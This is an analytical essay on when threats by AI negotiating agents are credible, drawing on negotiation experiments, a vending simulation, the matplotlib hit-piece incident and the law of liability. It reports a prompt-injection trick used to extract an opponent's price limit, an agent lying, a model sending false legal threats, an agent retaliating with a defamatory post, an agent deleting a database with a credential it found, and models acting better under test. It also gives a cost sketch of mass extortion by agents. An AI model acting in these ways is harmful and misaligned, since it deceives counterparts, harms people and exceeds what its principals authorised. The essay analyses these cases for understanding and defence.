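An agent's record could not have made up for that loss, because the agents met only in one-shot negotiations and the organisers hid each agent's nickname from its counterparts. An agent could negotiate hundreds of times without any opponent learning whether it had carried out an earlier threat. That made ρ, the chance that others would recognise an agent and know how it had behaved, zero, and therefore *R* was zero too.

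MIT Sloan describes the other agents as unwilling to tolerate the ruthless tactics, which suggests that some of them gave up profitable deals, as people do when they refuse low offers at their own expense. But every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, which also walked away from most negotiations in the commercial version of TERMS-Bench. Some agents may therefore have walked away more because of a weakness in that model than because of the ruthless tactics.

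Vaccaro compares the success of warm agents to that of "nice" programs in Robert Axelrod's repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments around 1980. The comparison is loose, because Axelrod's programs met the same opponent over many rounds and could punish it for failing to cooperate. In the MIT competition nobody could retaliate later, so warmth had to bring its benefits within a single negotiation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest studying agents with memories, for which a good first impression might matter more. Such a study could also test whether carrying out a threat early wins better terms later.

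An agent could be warm without being generous. One named "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all else, but also to use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It reached deals, claimed value for itself and left a good impression. In bargaining terms, it could be firm about price without giving the other side a reason to leave.

### Discovering what the other side will accept

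Another agent, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to a language model in text it reads. The agent sent its opponent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from the opponent's opening offer to its best and final one. The agent promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". It then asked "How am I supposed to do that?" whenever the opponent proposed something worse than it had revealed.

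The trick can defeat a bluff about leaving. Suppose a buyer's agent has revealed that it would pay up to 9,500 for the used machine. If it then threatens to leave unless the price falls to 8,500, the seller's agent has good reason to set *q*, the chance that the threat is real, near zero. But if the seller asks for 9,800, a threat to leave becomes more believable, because that price is above the limit the buyer revealed.

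"Inject+Voss" was among the best agents at claiming value, but in the bottom 12th percentile for the impression it left. In the competition, this lowered its ranking but didn't make any later opponent more suspicious. In a market where agents could recognise each other, others might refuse to negotiate with it or stop answering its questions, and *R* could be negative.

Before each negotiation, the competition's overall winner, "NegoMate", worked out what each term was worth and set a point at which it would walk away. This helps make a threat to leave genuine, but the agent still has to stick to that point and hide it from an opponent such as "Inject+Voss".

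### Colleagues' belongings

Agents traded real goods in Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. In the market whose deals the employees honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by either Claude Haiku 4.5 or the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was only $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, though the buyer and seller were the same people both times.

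Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their asking prices, which averaged about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for those prices, the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

The asking prices were also instructions, and they seem to have mattered more than telling an agent to be tough. One participant wanted his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", but that leaves out when to walk away and what else the buyer could get for the money. An agent with a limit and a real alternative has more to base a threat on.

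These results don't necessarily contradict the MIT competition, where more dominant instructions did change outcomes. Project Deal had far fewer negotiations, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Every agent in the competition ran on the same model, so the agents differed mainly in their instructions, while in Project Deal the models differed too. Project Deal's style instructions came from short interviews, whereas the MIT entrants were competing for prizes and could test and revise theirs.

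Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several interested buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked for $40 and accepted $35. When buyers are visibly competing, a seller can get better terms without explicitly threatening to leave, because each buyer can see that the seller could sell to someone else. The rival bid is *b* in the condition for a credible threat.

Another agent revealed its weak position before negotiations began. Its principal had asked it to play an exasperated cowboy, and in that role it advertised for a bike, said it had up to $100 to spend and called the search its "last hope". It eventually paid $65. If it had threatened to walk away over a price of $70, the seller would have had good reason to doubt the threat.

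Participants often failed to notice when they had a weaker agent. They rated the fairness of deals made by Opus at 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their results from Haiku. A principal who can't recognise poor terms may also fail to notice that its agent has given in to a bluff.

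### What an office market can show about threats

Project Deal provides little evidence of how often agents would threaten each other in business. When an item costs $12, a lawsuit would cost far more than the buyer or seller could recover, so *b* is far below *c*. Threatening to damage a colleague's reputation over $2 would be absurd for the same reason. Posting a message on the company's Slack takes almost no effort, but the buyer or seller would still have to work with that colleague afterwards.

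The agents traded under their principals' names, so people could easily find out whose agent had behaved badly. In an office, an agent's record of carrying out threats might make colleagues avoid its principal, which would make *R* negative. One participant told Claude that he wanted people to think of him as nice and "not a haggler".

The MIT competition and Project Deal therefore both leave out a market in which a firm negotiates with hundreds of suppliers and wants the next supplier to know that it carried out its last threat. Nobody in the competition could recognise a threatener. People in the Project Deal office could, but most of them had little to gain from being feared.

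Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The company also gave participants the money to spend, and Claude represented both sides. A similar market with agents from rival companies and contracts worth thousands would be more informative, especially if some firms expected to deal with each other again and others did not.

Even in this friendly market, agents made false statements. While arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent apologised for replying late and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a human on the internet. The lie was harmless here, but an agent could invent another buyer in the same way.

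### Trading books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled experiment. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor. Participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their preferences.

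Given two books, an agent correctly predicted its principal's preference 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the markets fell short mainly because agents lacked information about what people wanted, and less because they traded badly.

This creates a problem for threats to leave. An agent that has misunderstood its principal may threaten to reject one book and trade for another, then carry out the threat and get the book its principal likes less. The target should still take the threat seriously, because the agent will act on what it believes its principal wants. *b* is then positive in the agent's calculation but negative for the principal. If the 61% figure applied to the books in such threats, about two in five of the threats would be mistakes of this kind.

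Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Agents with "ruthless" instructions had a slight advantage, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the *Financial Times*. Some cooperative agents accepted books that their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get a book.

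Those cooperative agents would have trouble making a credible threat to leave. If an agent cares whether the other side gets a book, it loses something by walking away that its principal may not care about, which raises *c* in the agent's decision. A more ruthless opponent could demand the better book, knowing that the cooperative agent would rather take the worse one than leave somebody with nothing.

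The slight advantage for ruthless agents therefore fits the theory, but threats may not have caused it. A ruthless agent could do better just by refusing to make generous trades. A rerun could separate these explanations if some agents were told to be selfish but never threaten anyone, and others were told to be equally selfish and use threats when helpful.

The stronger effect of the model matters to a target estimating *q*. If agents on one model tend to carry out their threats whatever their instructions, the target could learn more from knowing the model than from reading the prompt. But Anthropic measured trading outcomes, and a model may get good terms without ever carrying out a threat.

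凤凰网 reports that Anthropic is also considering how wary its agents should be of other AI negotiators and how often they should consult their users. It has explored having users sign a document that confirms an agent's task and the rules it must follow. If the other side could verify this document, it could see the agent's instructions, as Schelling required, but the user might still be able to sign a new one during the talks.

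### Legal threats from a simulated vending business

Language models have also threatened to sue without good reason. In 2025 Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, published Vending-Bench, a simulated business in which a model manages a vending machine and orders stock from suppliers by email. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a long-superseded model, wrongly concluded that a supplier had taken its money without delivering. It sent increasingly extreme legal threats and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay.

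If the supplier had really kept the money, *b* would have been the payment that the business could recover in court. But the accusation was false, so a lawsuit would probably have won nothing and still cost money. The simulated business also had no reputation for suing that could have made up the difference. The model made the threat because it was confused about its orders, which no term in the condition captures.

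The deadline made the threat even less useful, because nobody could read the email and send the money in one second. A supplier would also have had reason to stop dealing with such a customer, which adds to *c*.

These emails show that an agent can make a legal threat because it has misunderstood the facts, without any strategy. A target should therefore check the claim before judging how determined the threatener is. Sending a delivery receipt may end the dispute more cheaply than offering a settlement. The emails don't show how often current agents would threaten suppliers.

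The problem would be more serious in a real business. Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it managed stock, set prices and had to avoid bankruptcy. If an agent in that position threatened to sue a supplier, the supplier would have to consider whether the company behind the agent would bring the lawsuit, because the agent might be willing to sue but unable to.

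### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent harmed Scott Shambaugh after he turned it down. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a chart-drawing library for the Python programming language that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. AI agents had been sending open-source projects large numbers of poor contributions, so matplotlib required a human who could show they understood any new code.

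*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) is Shambaugh's own account of his dispute with an agent using the name MJ Rathbun. The agent submitted a change meant to make the software faster, and Shambaugh closed the request, a step he considered routine under the policy. The agent then researched his past contributions and personal information and published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, with invented details presented as facts.

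In a second post, about its "war" against gatekeeping, the agent wrote that research could be used as a weapon and that others should fight back. When Shambaugh wrote about the attack on 12 February, he thought it unlikely that a human had told the agent to do it, but nobody had identified the person who ran the agent. Shambaugh reported in a follow-up post that this person had since come forward.

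Shambaugh describes the attack as an attempt to bully him into accepting the code, and connects it with blackmail. By his account, the agent had asked him to accept its code, but had not threatened to attack him if he refused before it published the attack. He therefore had no chance to weigh the harm of an attack against the drawbacks of accepting the code.

The attack was a punishment with no prior threat. The published extracts also contain no offer to remove the post if he changed his mind, so he had little reason to think accepting the code would end the harm.

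Although the agent made no threat, the condition b + R ≥ c can help explain the punishment, mainly because *c* was very low. An agent can research and write a post for little money, and it has no job or friendships to lose. Its operator was also unknown at first, which made it harder to hold anyone responsible.

The low cost explains why little deterred the agent, but not why it attacked him. Publishing did not get its code accepted, so there was no obvious *b*. It wrote like a person angry about a rejection they thought was unfair, and its instructions or training may have led it to respond that way.

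A record of retaliation could have helped MJ Rathbun even without a prior threat, just as a chain store that fights its early rivals can deter later ones. The agent used a public account and wrote about the dispute under the same name, so another maintainer who recognised the name might have hesitated to reject its code.

That advantage could easily have been a disadvantage, because a maintainer who knew about the attack might have blocked the account before reading its next submission. Maintainers might also have associated the attack with AI agents in general. Other agents would then benefit if maintainers became afraid of them, or suffer if more projects excluded them. Nothing in Shambaugh's description of the incident shows that the agent considered either result.

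Matplotlib's policy offered some protection against a real threat of this kind. If a maintainer has no authority to accept code without a responsible human, threatening that maintainer can't easily get the code accepted. The maintainer is in a position similar to that of Schelling's trade negotiators, who could discuss only cheese and automobiles. The policy deters a threat only if the threatener knows about it and cares about getting a concession. It would not stop an agent that attacked people out of something like spite.

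The harm could also outlast the dispute. Shambaugh worried that an AI system screening him for a future job might find the post and treat its accusations as true. A human might instead click through to the original discussion and see what had happened. Automated readers could therefore increase *h* in the target's condition, q × h ≥ d, even if few people took the post seriously.

AI agents could make it possible to deliberately threaten people with exposure more cheaply and on a much larger scale. Shambaugh gives the example of someone who receives a message containing intimate details and pays $10,000 to keep an affair secret. Suppose an agent spends $2 researching and writing to each of 1,000 people, and demands $10,000 from each. A single payment would be five times the total cost of $2,000. Publishing the claims about those who refused would cost little more, and a modest record of doing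 so could make the next round of threats credible.

The targets would still have reason to doubt that the agent would keep quiet after being paid. Shambaugh points out that people run such agents on their own computers, using freely available software that no central company can shut down. A target might have to decide whether to pay before knowing who operated the agent, whether that person could control it, or whether another copy had the same information.

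## Who can sue, be sued and be recognised

A target that cannot find out who operates an agent has nobody to sue. Without that liability, carrying out a threat costs the agent less, so c falls and the threat is stronger. But the agent also has no fixed reputation, so it gains less by carrying out the threat. This lowers R and makes the threat weaker.

In the earlier example, the buyer's firm could publish damaging claims about the seller at a cost of 200, and a record of carrying out threats was worth 450 if others always recognised it. Suppose the claims are false and a seller who can identify the publisher has a 20% chance of winning 3,000 in damages. Publishing under the firm's own name then costs 800 on average.

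| How the buyer's agent appears | R | c | Is the threat to publish credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own name, false claims | 450 | 800 | No |
| Temporary account that nobody can trace | 0 | 200 | No |
| Lasting pseudonym that nobody can trace, recognised half the time | 225 | 200 | Yes |
| Firm's own name, true claims | 450 | 200 | Yes |

A firm can escape liability by making threats through a temporary account or a lasting pseudonym, but only the pseudonym keeps a track record. A threat from the pseudonym is therefore credible, even though the same threat under the firm's own name is not. The record helps only in dealings under the pseudonym, so it is less useful in ordinary trade, where the other side usually wants to know whom it is contracting with, than it would be to a professional extortionist.

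Missing liability does weaken an agent's promises of silence, and a threat to sue still needs a plaintiff whom a court will recognise.

### The person behind the agent

A party with legal personality can own property, make contracts and take part in lawsuits. People and companies have it, but AI systems do not, according to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025), which describes a paper by the Law Commission of England and Wales. In the United States, Idaho passed a law denying AI systems legal personality in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* also lists Tennessee.

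Software can still form contracts. Under the Idaho Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, the electronic agents of two parties can make a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. Every state except New York has adopted the uniform act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. In Idaho, two AI agents could therefore agree on a binding price for the machine, but only their principals could sue over it.

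UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, has published a model law on automated contracting, which binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under this law, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The guide to the model law describes such systems as tools with "no independent will or legal personality". It also treats negotiation as part of forming a contract and lists demands among the actions a system can take, so a firm could not disown a demand merely because its agent wrote it. The rule only identifies the responsible person, and other law determines what that person owes.

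Courts have reached similar results for statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a chatbot on the airline's website had told Jake Moffatt that customers could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on another page, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal found that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, called the argument "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. The case was about careless information, so it is only indirect evidence of how a court would treat a threat.

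A Munich case is closer to an exposure threat because it involved damaging claims about a business. When people searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for a scam, Google's AI Overview answered yes and described subscription traps. It had confused the publisher with unrelated firms, and none of the pages it linked to made that connection. On 28 May 2026 the regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation. The judges treated the claims as Google's own statements because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone could influence its algorithms. The publisher did not have to prove that Google was at fault, and it did not matter that readers could have checked the links.

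The ruling is not final, and Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. Days later, a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own statements, although that was a trademark and unfair-competition case, as Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains. In the Munich case, one company both supplied and ran the AI, so the court's reasoning doesn't settle whether the buyer's firm or the developer is responsible for what an agent publishes when the firm runs it on a model rented from the developer.

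US courts are likely to ask whether the firm that deployed an agent authorised its conduct, according to lawyers cited in Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI itself caused the harm. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, took a similar position in September 2026. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does so, nobody asks what to do about the tool. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that no rule or court decision yet supports those remarks. In 2024, Ferguson had argued that a developer should not be liable merely because customers could use its product to deceive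 people.

Nobody can sue an AI agent, but a target that knows who the agent's principal is can usually sue the principal. The risk of a lawsuit raises c for the principal, but an agent whose instructions mention only the price may still publish false claims.

### Companies run by agents

Some governments are considering whether to allow companies run by AI agents. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, July 2026) describes a Delaware proposal for a legal entity through which an agent could sign contracts, own property and face lawsuits, under a regulator's supervision. It was still a proposal in November (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). By then, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee had asked the state's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, 2026, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*). In Argentina, President Javier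 Milei sent the Senate a draft law in May that would create a corporate category for AI-operated businesses (PYMNTS, 2026, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*).

Such a company could threaten to sue in its own name, and others could hold it to a promise of silence. But it can lose only what it owns. If the buyer's agent runs a company with assets of 500, a 20% chance of a judgment for 3,000 costs the company only 100 on average, so publishing the false claims costs 300 instead of 800.

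Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises Claudio Zucca's argument that owners could split their activity among many such entities, because creating one costs almost nothing. Requiring each entity to hold a minimum amount of capital would then do little to make its owners careful. Victims of an agent's threats might be able to sue it in theory, but it could have no money to pay them.

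### When the threat itself is unlawful

A threat can be a crime even if the threatened act is legal. In England, section 21 of the Theft Act 1968 defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand with menaces, made for gain or to cause someone a loss. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes that they have reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. A buyer who threatens to sue unless the seller refunds the price of a broken machine would normally meet this test, but one who threatens to reveal a director's affair unless the seller lowers its price would not, even if the affair is real.

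American courts have also treated threats to sue more leniently than threats to publish. In *United States v. Pendergraft* (2002), a federal appeals court held that a threat to sue a county was not extortion under federal law, even though it was backed by false statements. Groundless lawsuits can still bring other penalties. In *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006), the California Supreme Court found that a lawyer had committed extortion by threatening to publicise a rape accusation against the dancer Michael Flatley unless he paid.

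Laws against blackmail punish the demand, whether or not the threatener carries out the threat. The threatener has already committed the offence by the time the target refuses, so the penalty may do more to deter threats than to make them less credible. It still adds something to c, because once the claims are public, the target has little left to protect by keeping quiet and more reason to show the demand to the police.

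The English test depends on what the person making the demand believed, which is hard to apply if an AI agent wrote the demand and its principal never saw it. UNCITRAL considered a similar problem in contract law while drafting the model law. One suggestion was to infer a person's state of mind from how they had programmed the system and the circumstances in which they used it, but the drafters left the question to judges. The main American hacking statute is similarly limited. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the statute requires a person to have acted intentionally, so it fits poorly with what agents do on their own. A principal that didn't know its agent was blackmailing someone might therefore avoid a criminal conviction but still lose a civil case.

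### Threats without authority and operators nobody can find

Suppose the buyer's firm told its agent only to negotiate the price, and the agent threatened to publish damaging claims. Under the model law, the threat would still count as the firm's. Under an optional article, the other side may not rely on an agent's action if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it. This could release a firm whose agent sold the machine for 1, but it would not excuse a firm whose agent made an unlawful threat, because the seller is complaining about the threat rather than relying on it. Under ordinary agency law, a principal that learns of an unauthorised act and keeps the benefit can also become responsible for it.

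An agent's lack of authority weakens a threat to sue more than a threat to publish. An agent can rarely start a lawsuit without its principal's approval, so the seller should ask whether anyone at the buyer's firm has decided to sue. To publish, an agent needs only access to an account. Brinsa describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, that deleted the company's live database. The company had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the agent had found a credential that allowed the deletion. A principal that doesn't want its agent to publish threats or accusations should therefore forbid this in the prompt and also withhold the access the agent would need to do it.

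None of these rules helps a target that cannot find the person behind the agent. Whittaker's *Should AI be given legal personality?* says the Law Commission regards this as a key difficulty. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* reports that the Commission also warned of cases in which nobody would be liable for an AI system's conduct. A target can ask the website that hosts the claims to remove them, or ask a court to make the website identify the account holder. If the operator runs the agent on a private computer, there may be no company with logs that could identify the operator.

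For the lasting pseudonym in the table, the threat stops being credible once the chance that the seller can identify the operator exceeds about 4%. The pseudonym's record is worth 225 and publishing costs 200, which leaves a margin of 25, while liability would cost an identifiable operator 600 on average. An operator who expects to stay anonymous when the agent publishes may still become known later. In the matplotlib case, the operator was unknown at first but later came forward.

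### Whether people now file more claims

AI makes a threat to sue more credible if it lowers the cost of suing, but some claims were already cheap to bring. Moffatt had no lawyer, paid C$125 in tribunal fees and got them back after winning. In a case like that, an AI system can help mainly by finding the relevant rules and drafting the documents.

There is good evidence that people use AI this way. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about filings containing material an AI made up, such as citations to nonexistent cases. By the end of 2025 it held more than 500 decisions, many involving people without lawyers. The database covers only filings in which a court noticed a problem, so the number of people who use AI to prepare a case must be much larger.

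The same database also shows that a lawsuit can be expensive even when drafting is cheap. A litigant whose filing contains invented cases may have to pay a penalty or the other side's costs, and both add to c. Some companies have also exaggerated what their software can do. In 2024 the FTC took action against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about the abilities of the "robot lawyer" it advertised.

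It is harder to show that AI has caused people to file more claims. Filings also rise when unemployment increases, fees fall or a law creates new rights, so a higher total would not be enough. A convincing study would compare types of claim that AI can largely prepare with types that still need expert witnesses or court appearances, before and after good models became available. If only the first group grew, AI would be the likely cause.

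A threat to sue can also become less informative when legal letters are cheap to draft. A detailed letter used to show that the sender had probably paid a lawyer and so was more likely to sue. An AI agent can write an equally polished letter for almost nothing, even for a principal who doesn't intend to sue. The seller learns more from a stamped claim form, because the buyer's side must have paid the court fee and someone at the firm has probably approved the claim.

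### Cheap pseudonyms

A record is useful only if its owner cannot easily escape it. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, many players meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each can cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see the history of each name, but a player can drop a name and return under a new one at no cost.

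If players trusted all newcomers, someone could cheat in every round by changing names each time, but if they trusted nobody, they would lose the gains from cooperation. Friedman and Resnick found that cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players until they have a good record. Even honest newcomers must accept this, because dishonest players can pretend to be new. Friedman and Resnick also proved that, when players occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium can achieve much more cooperation.

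For example, suppose an agent can gain 600 by breaking a promise and then starting again under a new name. Starting again must cost at least 600 to deter this, so every newcomer must expect to lose that much in its early deals. A marketplace could instead charge 600 for each name and let others trust newcomers immediately, but then anyone who expected to gain less than 600 from trading would stay out. Friedman and Resnick also proposed a free pseudonym that nobody can replace. An intermediary would use encryption to give each person one name per marketplace without learning which name belonged to whom.

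AI agents make the problem worse, since software can open many accounts in the time a person takes to open one. A threatener that has carried out its threats benefits from keeping its name, because targets who recognise it are more likely to pay, while one that backed down, or took the money and then demanded more, benefits from a new name. New names will therefore belong both to real newcomers and to agents hiding a bad record, so targets have good reason to discount the threats and the promises of silence made under them.

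### Identifiers and signed mandates

Several proposals would make an agent's history harder to discard. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, suggested giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that others could use to look up information about it, such as its safety certificates. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, would add public registers of agents' identities and of feedback from those who had dealt with them.

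An identifier attached to a single copy of a model helps little with threats, because the copy may disappear when the negotiation ends. The identifier needs to be linked to something that lasts, such as the principal's name or a deposit. Ratings can also mislead, because a firm could set up fifty agents to praise one another, or to report that they had all given in to its threats. Most business negotiations are also confidential, so the other side may be unwilling or unable to report what happened.

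Platforms can also require agents to identify themselves and exclude those that refuse. In March 2026 a US federal court temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into Amazon customers' accounts. The customers had given permission but Amazon had not, and the case is now before an appeals court, according to Competition Policy International. If the ruling stands, a marketplace could ban an agent that made unlawful threats, even if its principal still wanted to use it. The ban would add to c unless the principal could return with another agent under a new name.

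Anthropic has explored a signed document that would set out an agent's task and rules, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2026, citing a person close to the company. Anthropic declined to comment. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) likens the document to a power of attorney. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses signed mandates more narrowly, to prove that a user authorised a purchase.

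A signed mandate would make most threats to leave or sue more credible and most unlawful threats less credible. If the buyer's mandate says that the agent may leave when the price exceeds 7,400, the seller has better evidence that a threat to leave is real. A mandate that authorised legal action would show that a person at the firm had at least considered suing. An exposure threat is different because few firms would sign a document that authorised blackmail, and a mandate that carried the firm's name would give the seller someone to sue.

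A mandate could also protect the firm that signs it. Suppose it states that the agent has no authority to make threats, and the seller has read it. If the agent then makes a threat, the seller can infer that it is malfunctioning or has broken its instructions, and can contact the firm instead of paying. But the seller still has to consider whether the agent is able to publish, as the deletion at PocketOS shows.

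Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers have also suggested certifying agents. They point out that brokers and financial advisers must pass licensing exams, and would add a test of whether an agent has understood its client. Parties can also set their own rules by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft published in May 2026, offers standard terms for firms that use automated systems to deal with each other. The European Law Institute has not yet approved the draft. Such terms are more useful to firms that expect to deal with each other repeatedly than to a stranger who receives a threat from an unknown account.

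### A model may have a better record than a person

An AI agent that exists for one negotiation has no history, but the model it runs on may have a very long one. A seller can also rehearse the negotiation with the same model and instructions, which it cannot do with a human buyer. If the agent carries out its threat in 60 of 100 runs, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. With the same proportion in 1,000 runs, the range narrows to 57% to 63%.

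Other evidence suggests that a model's tendencies are fairly stable. The models in TERMS-Bench kept their bargaining style against different counterparts, and Anthropic's models were the only ones that never made threats in CaML's tests. In Anthropic's book market, telling agents to be ruthless improved their results by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to Colliander, replacing the company's cheapest model with a more capable one improved results six times as much.

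Developers also publish rules for their models, which few people do for themselves. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, a long document that describes how the model should behave. In a negotiation, Claude should represent only its own principal but be honest and considerate towards the other side. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. A developer has reason to take such rules seriously, because a single case of extortion could drive away customers who had nothing to do with the dispute. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC can also hold leading developers to the safety commitments they made at the White House in autumn 2026.

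Unlike the chain store's reputation, this kind of record leaves R close to zero. But the target only needs to know q, which it can estimate from tests even if the agent has no reason to follow through. The model resembles an obstinate type whose behavior everyone can observe in advance.

That record may also make promises more credible than threats. If a model reliably keeps its word and refuses to publish private information, a target can trust its promises and disbelieve its threats. A principal who wanted to extort money would have to choose a different model or get around the rules.

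### What can make the model's record misleading

The most obvious problem is that an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions as well as its model. Every agent in the MIT competition ran on the same model, yet their results varied with the entrants' instructions. In CaML's tests, even a job title changed how coercive some models were. A seller that knows the model but not the prompt may be testing an agent quite unlike the one it faces. The signed mandate would help if it included the full instructions, but a firm would not want to reveal its price limit along with them.

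A developer can also release a new version of a model every few months, and a firm may switch its agent to that version without telling anyone, so a record of earlier negotiations may describe a model the firm no longer uses. Human negotiators change too, but seldom all at once. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than in a real dispute, which would lead the seller to set q too low.

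The seller may also be wrong about which model it is facing. An agent can claim to run on any model, and someone can retrain an open model until it behaves quite differently, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues did.

Even a few false claims of this kind can do a lot of damage. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 agents claim to run on a cautious model and 800 of them do. Those 800 make a threat in 2% of negotiations and carry out 5% of their threats. The other 200 make a threat in 20% of negotiations and carry out 60% of them. If each agent negotiates once, the 800 cautious agents make 16 threats and the other 200 make 40.

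Before hearing a threat, a seller would be right to think that the agent is probably genuine. The threat raises the chance that the agent is an impostor from 20% to about 71%, and q is then about 44%. A seller that would lose 3,000 if the agent published, and could prevent this by paying 1,000, should pay if q is at least 33%, so it should pay here. If it had relied on the cautious model's good record, it would have refused. The seller needs proof of which model wrote the threat before relying on that record, because the cautious model would almost never make such a threat, and receiving one is therefore a reason to doubt that it came from that model.
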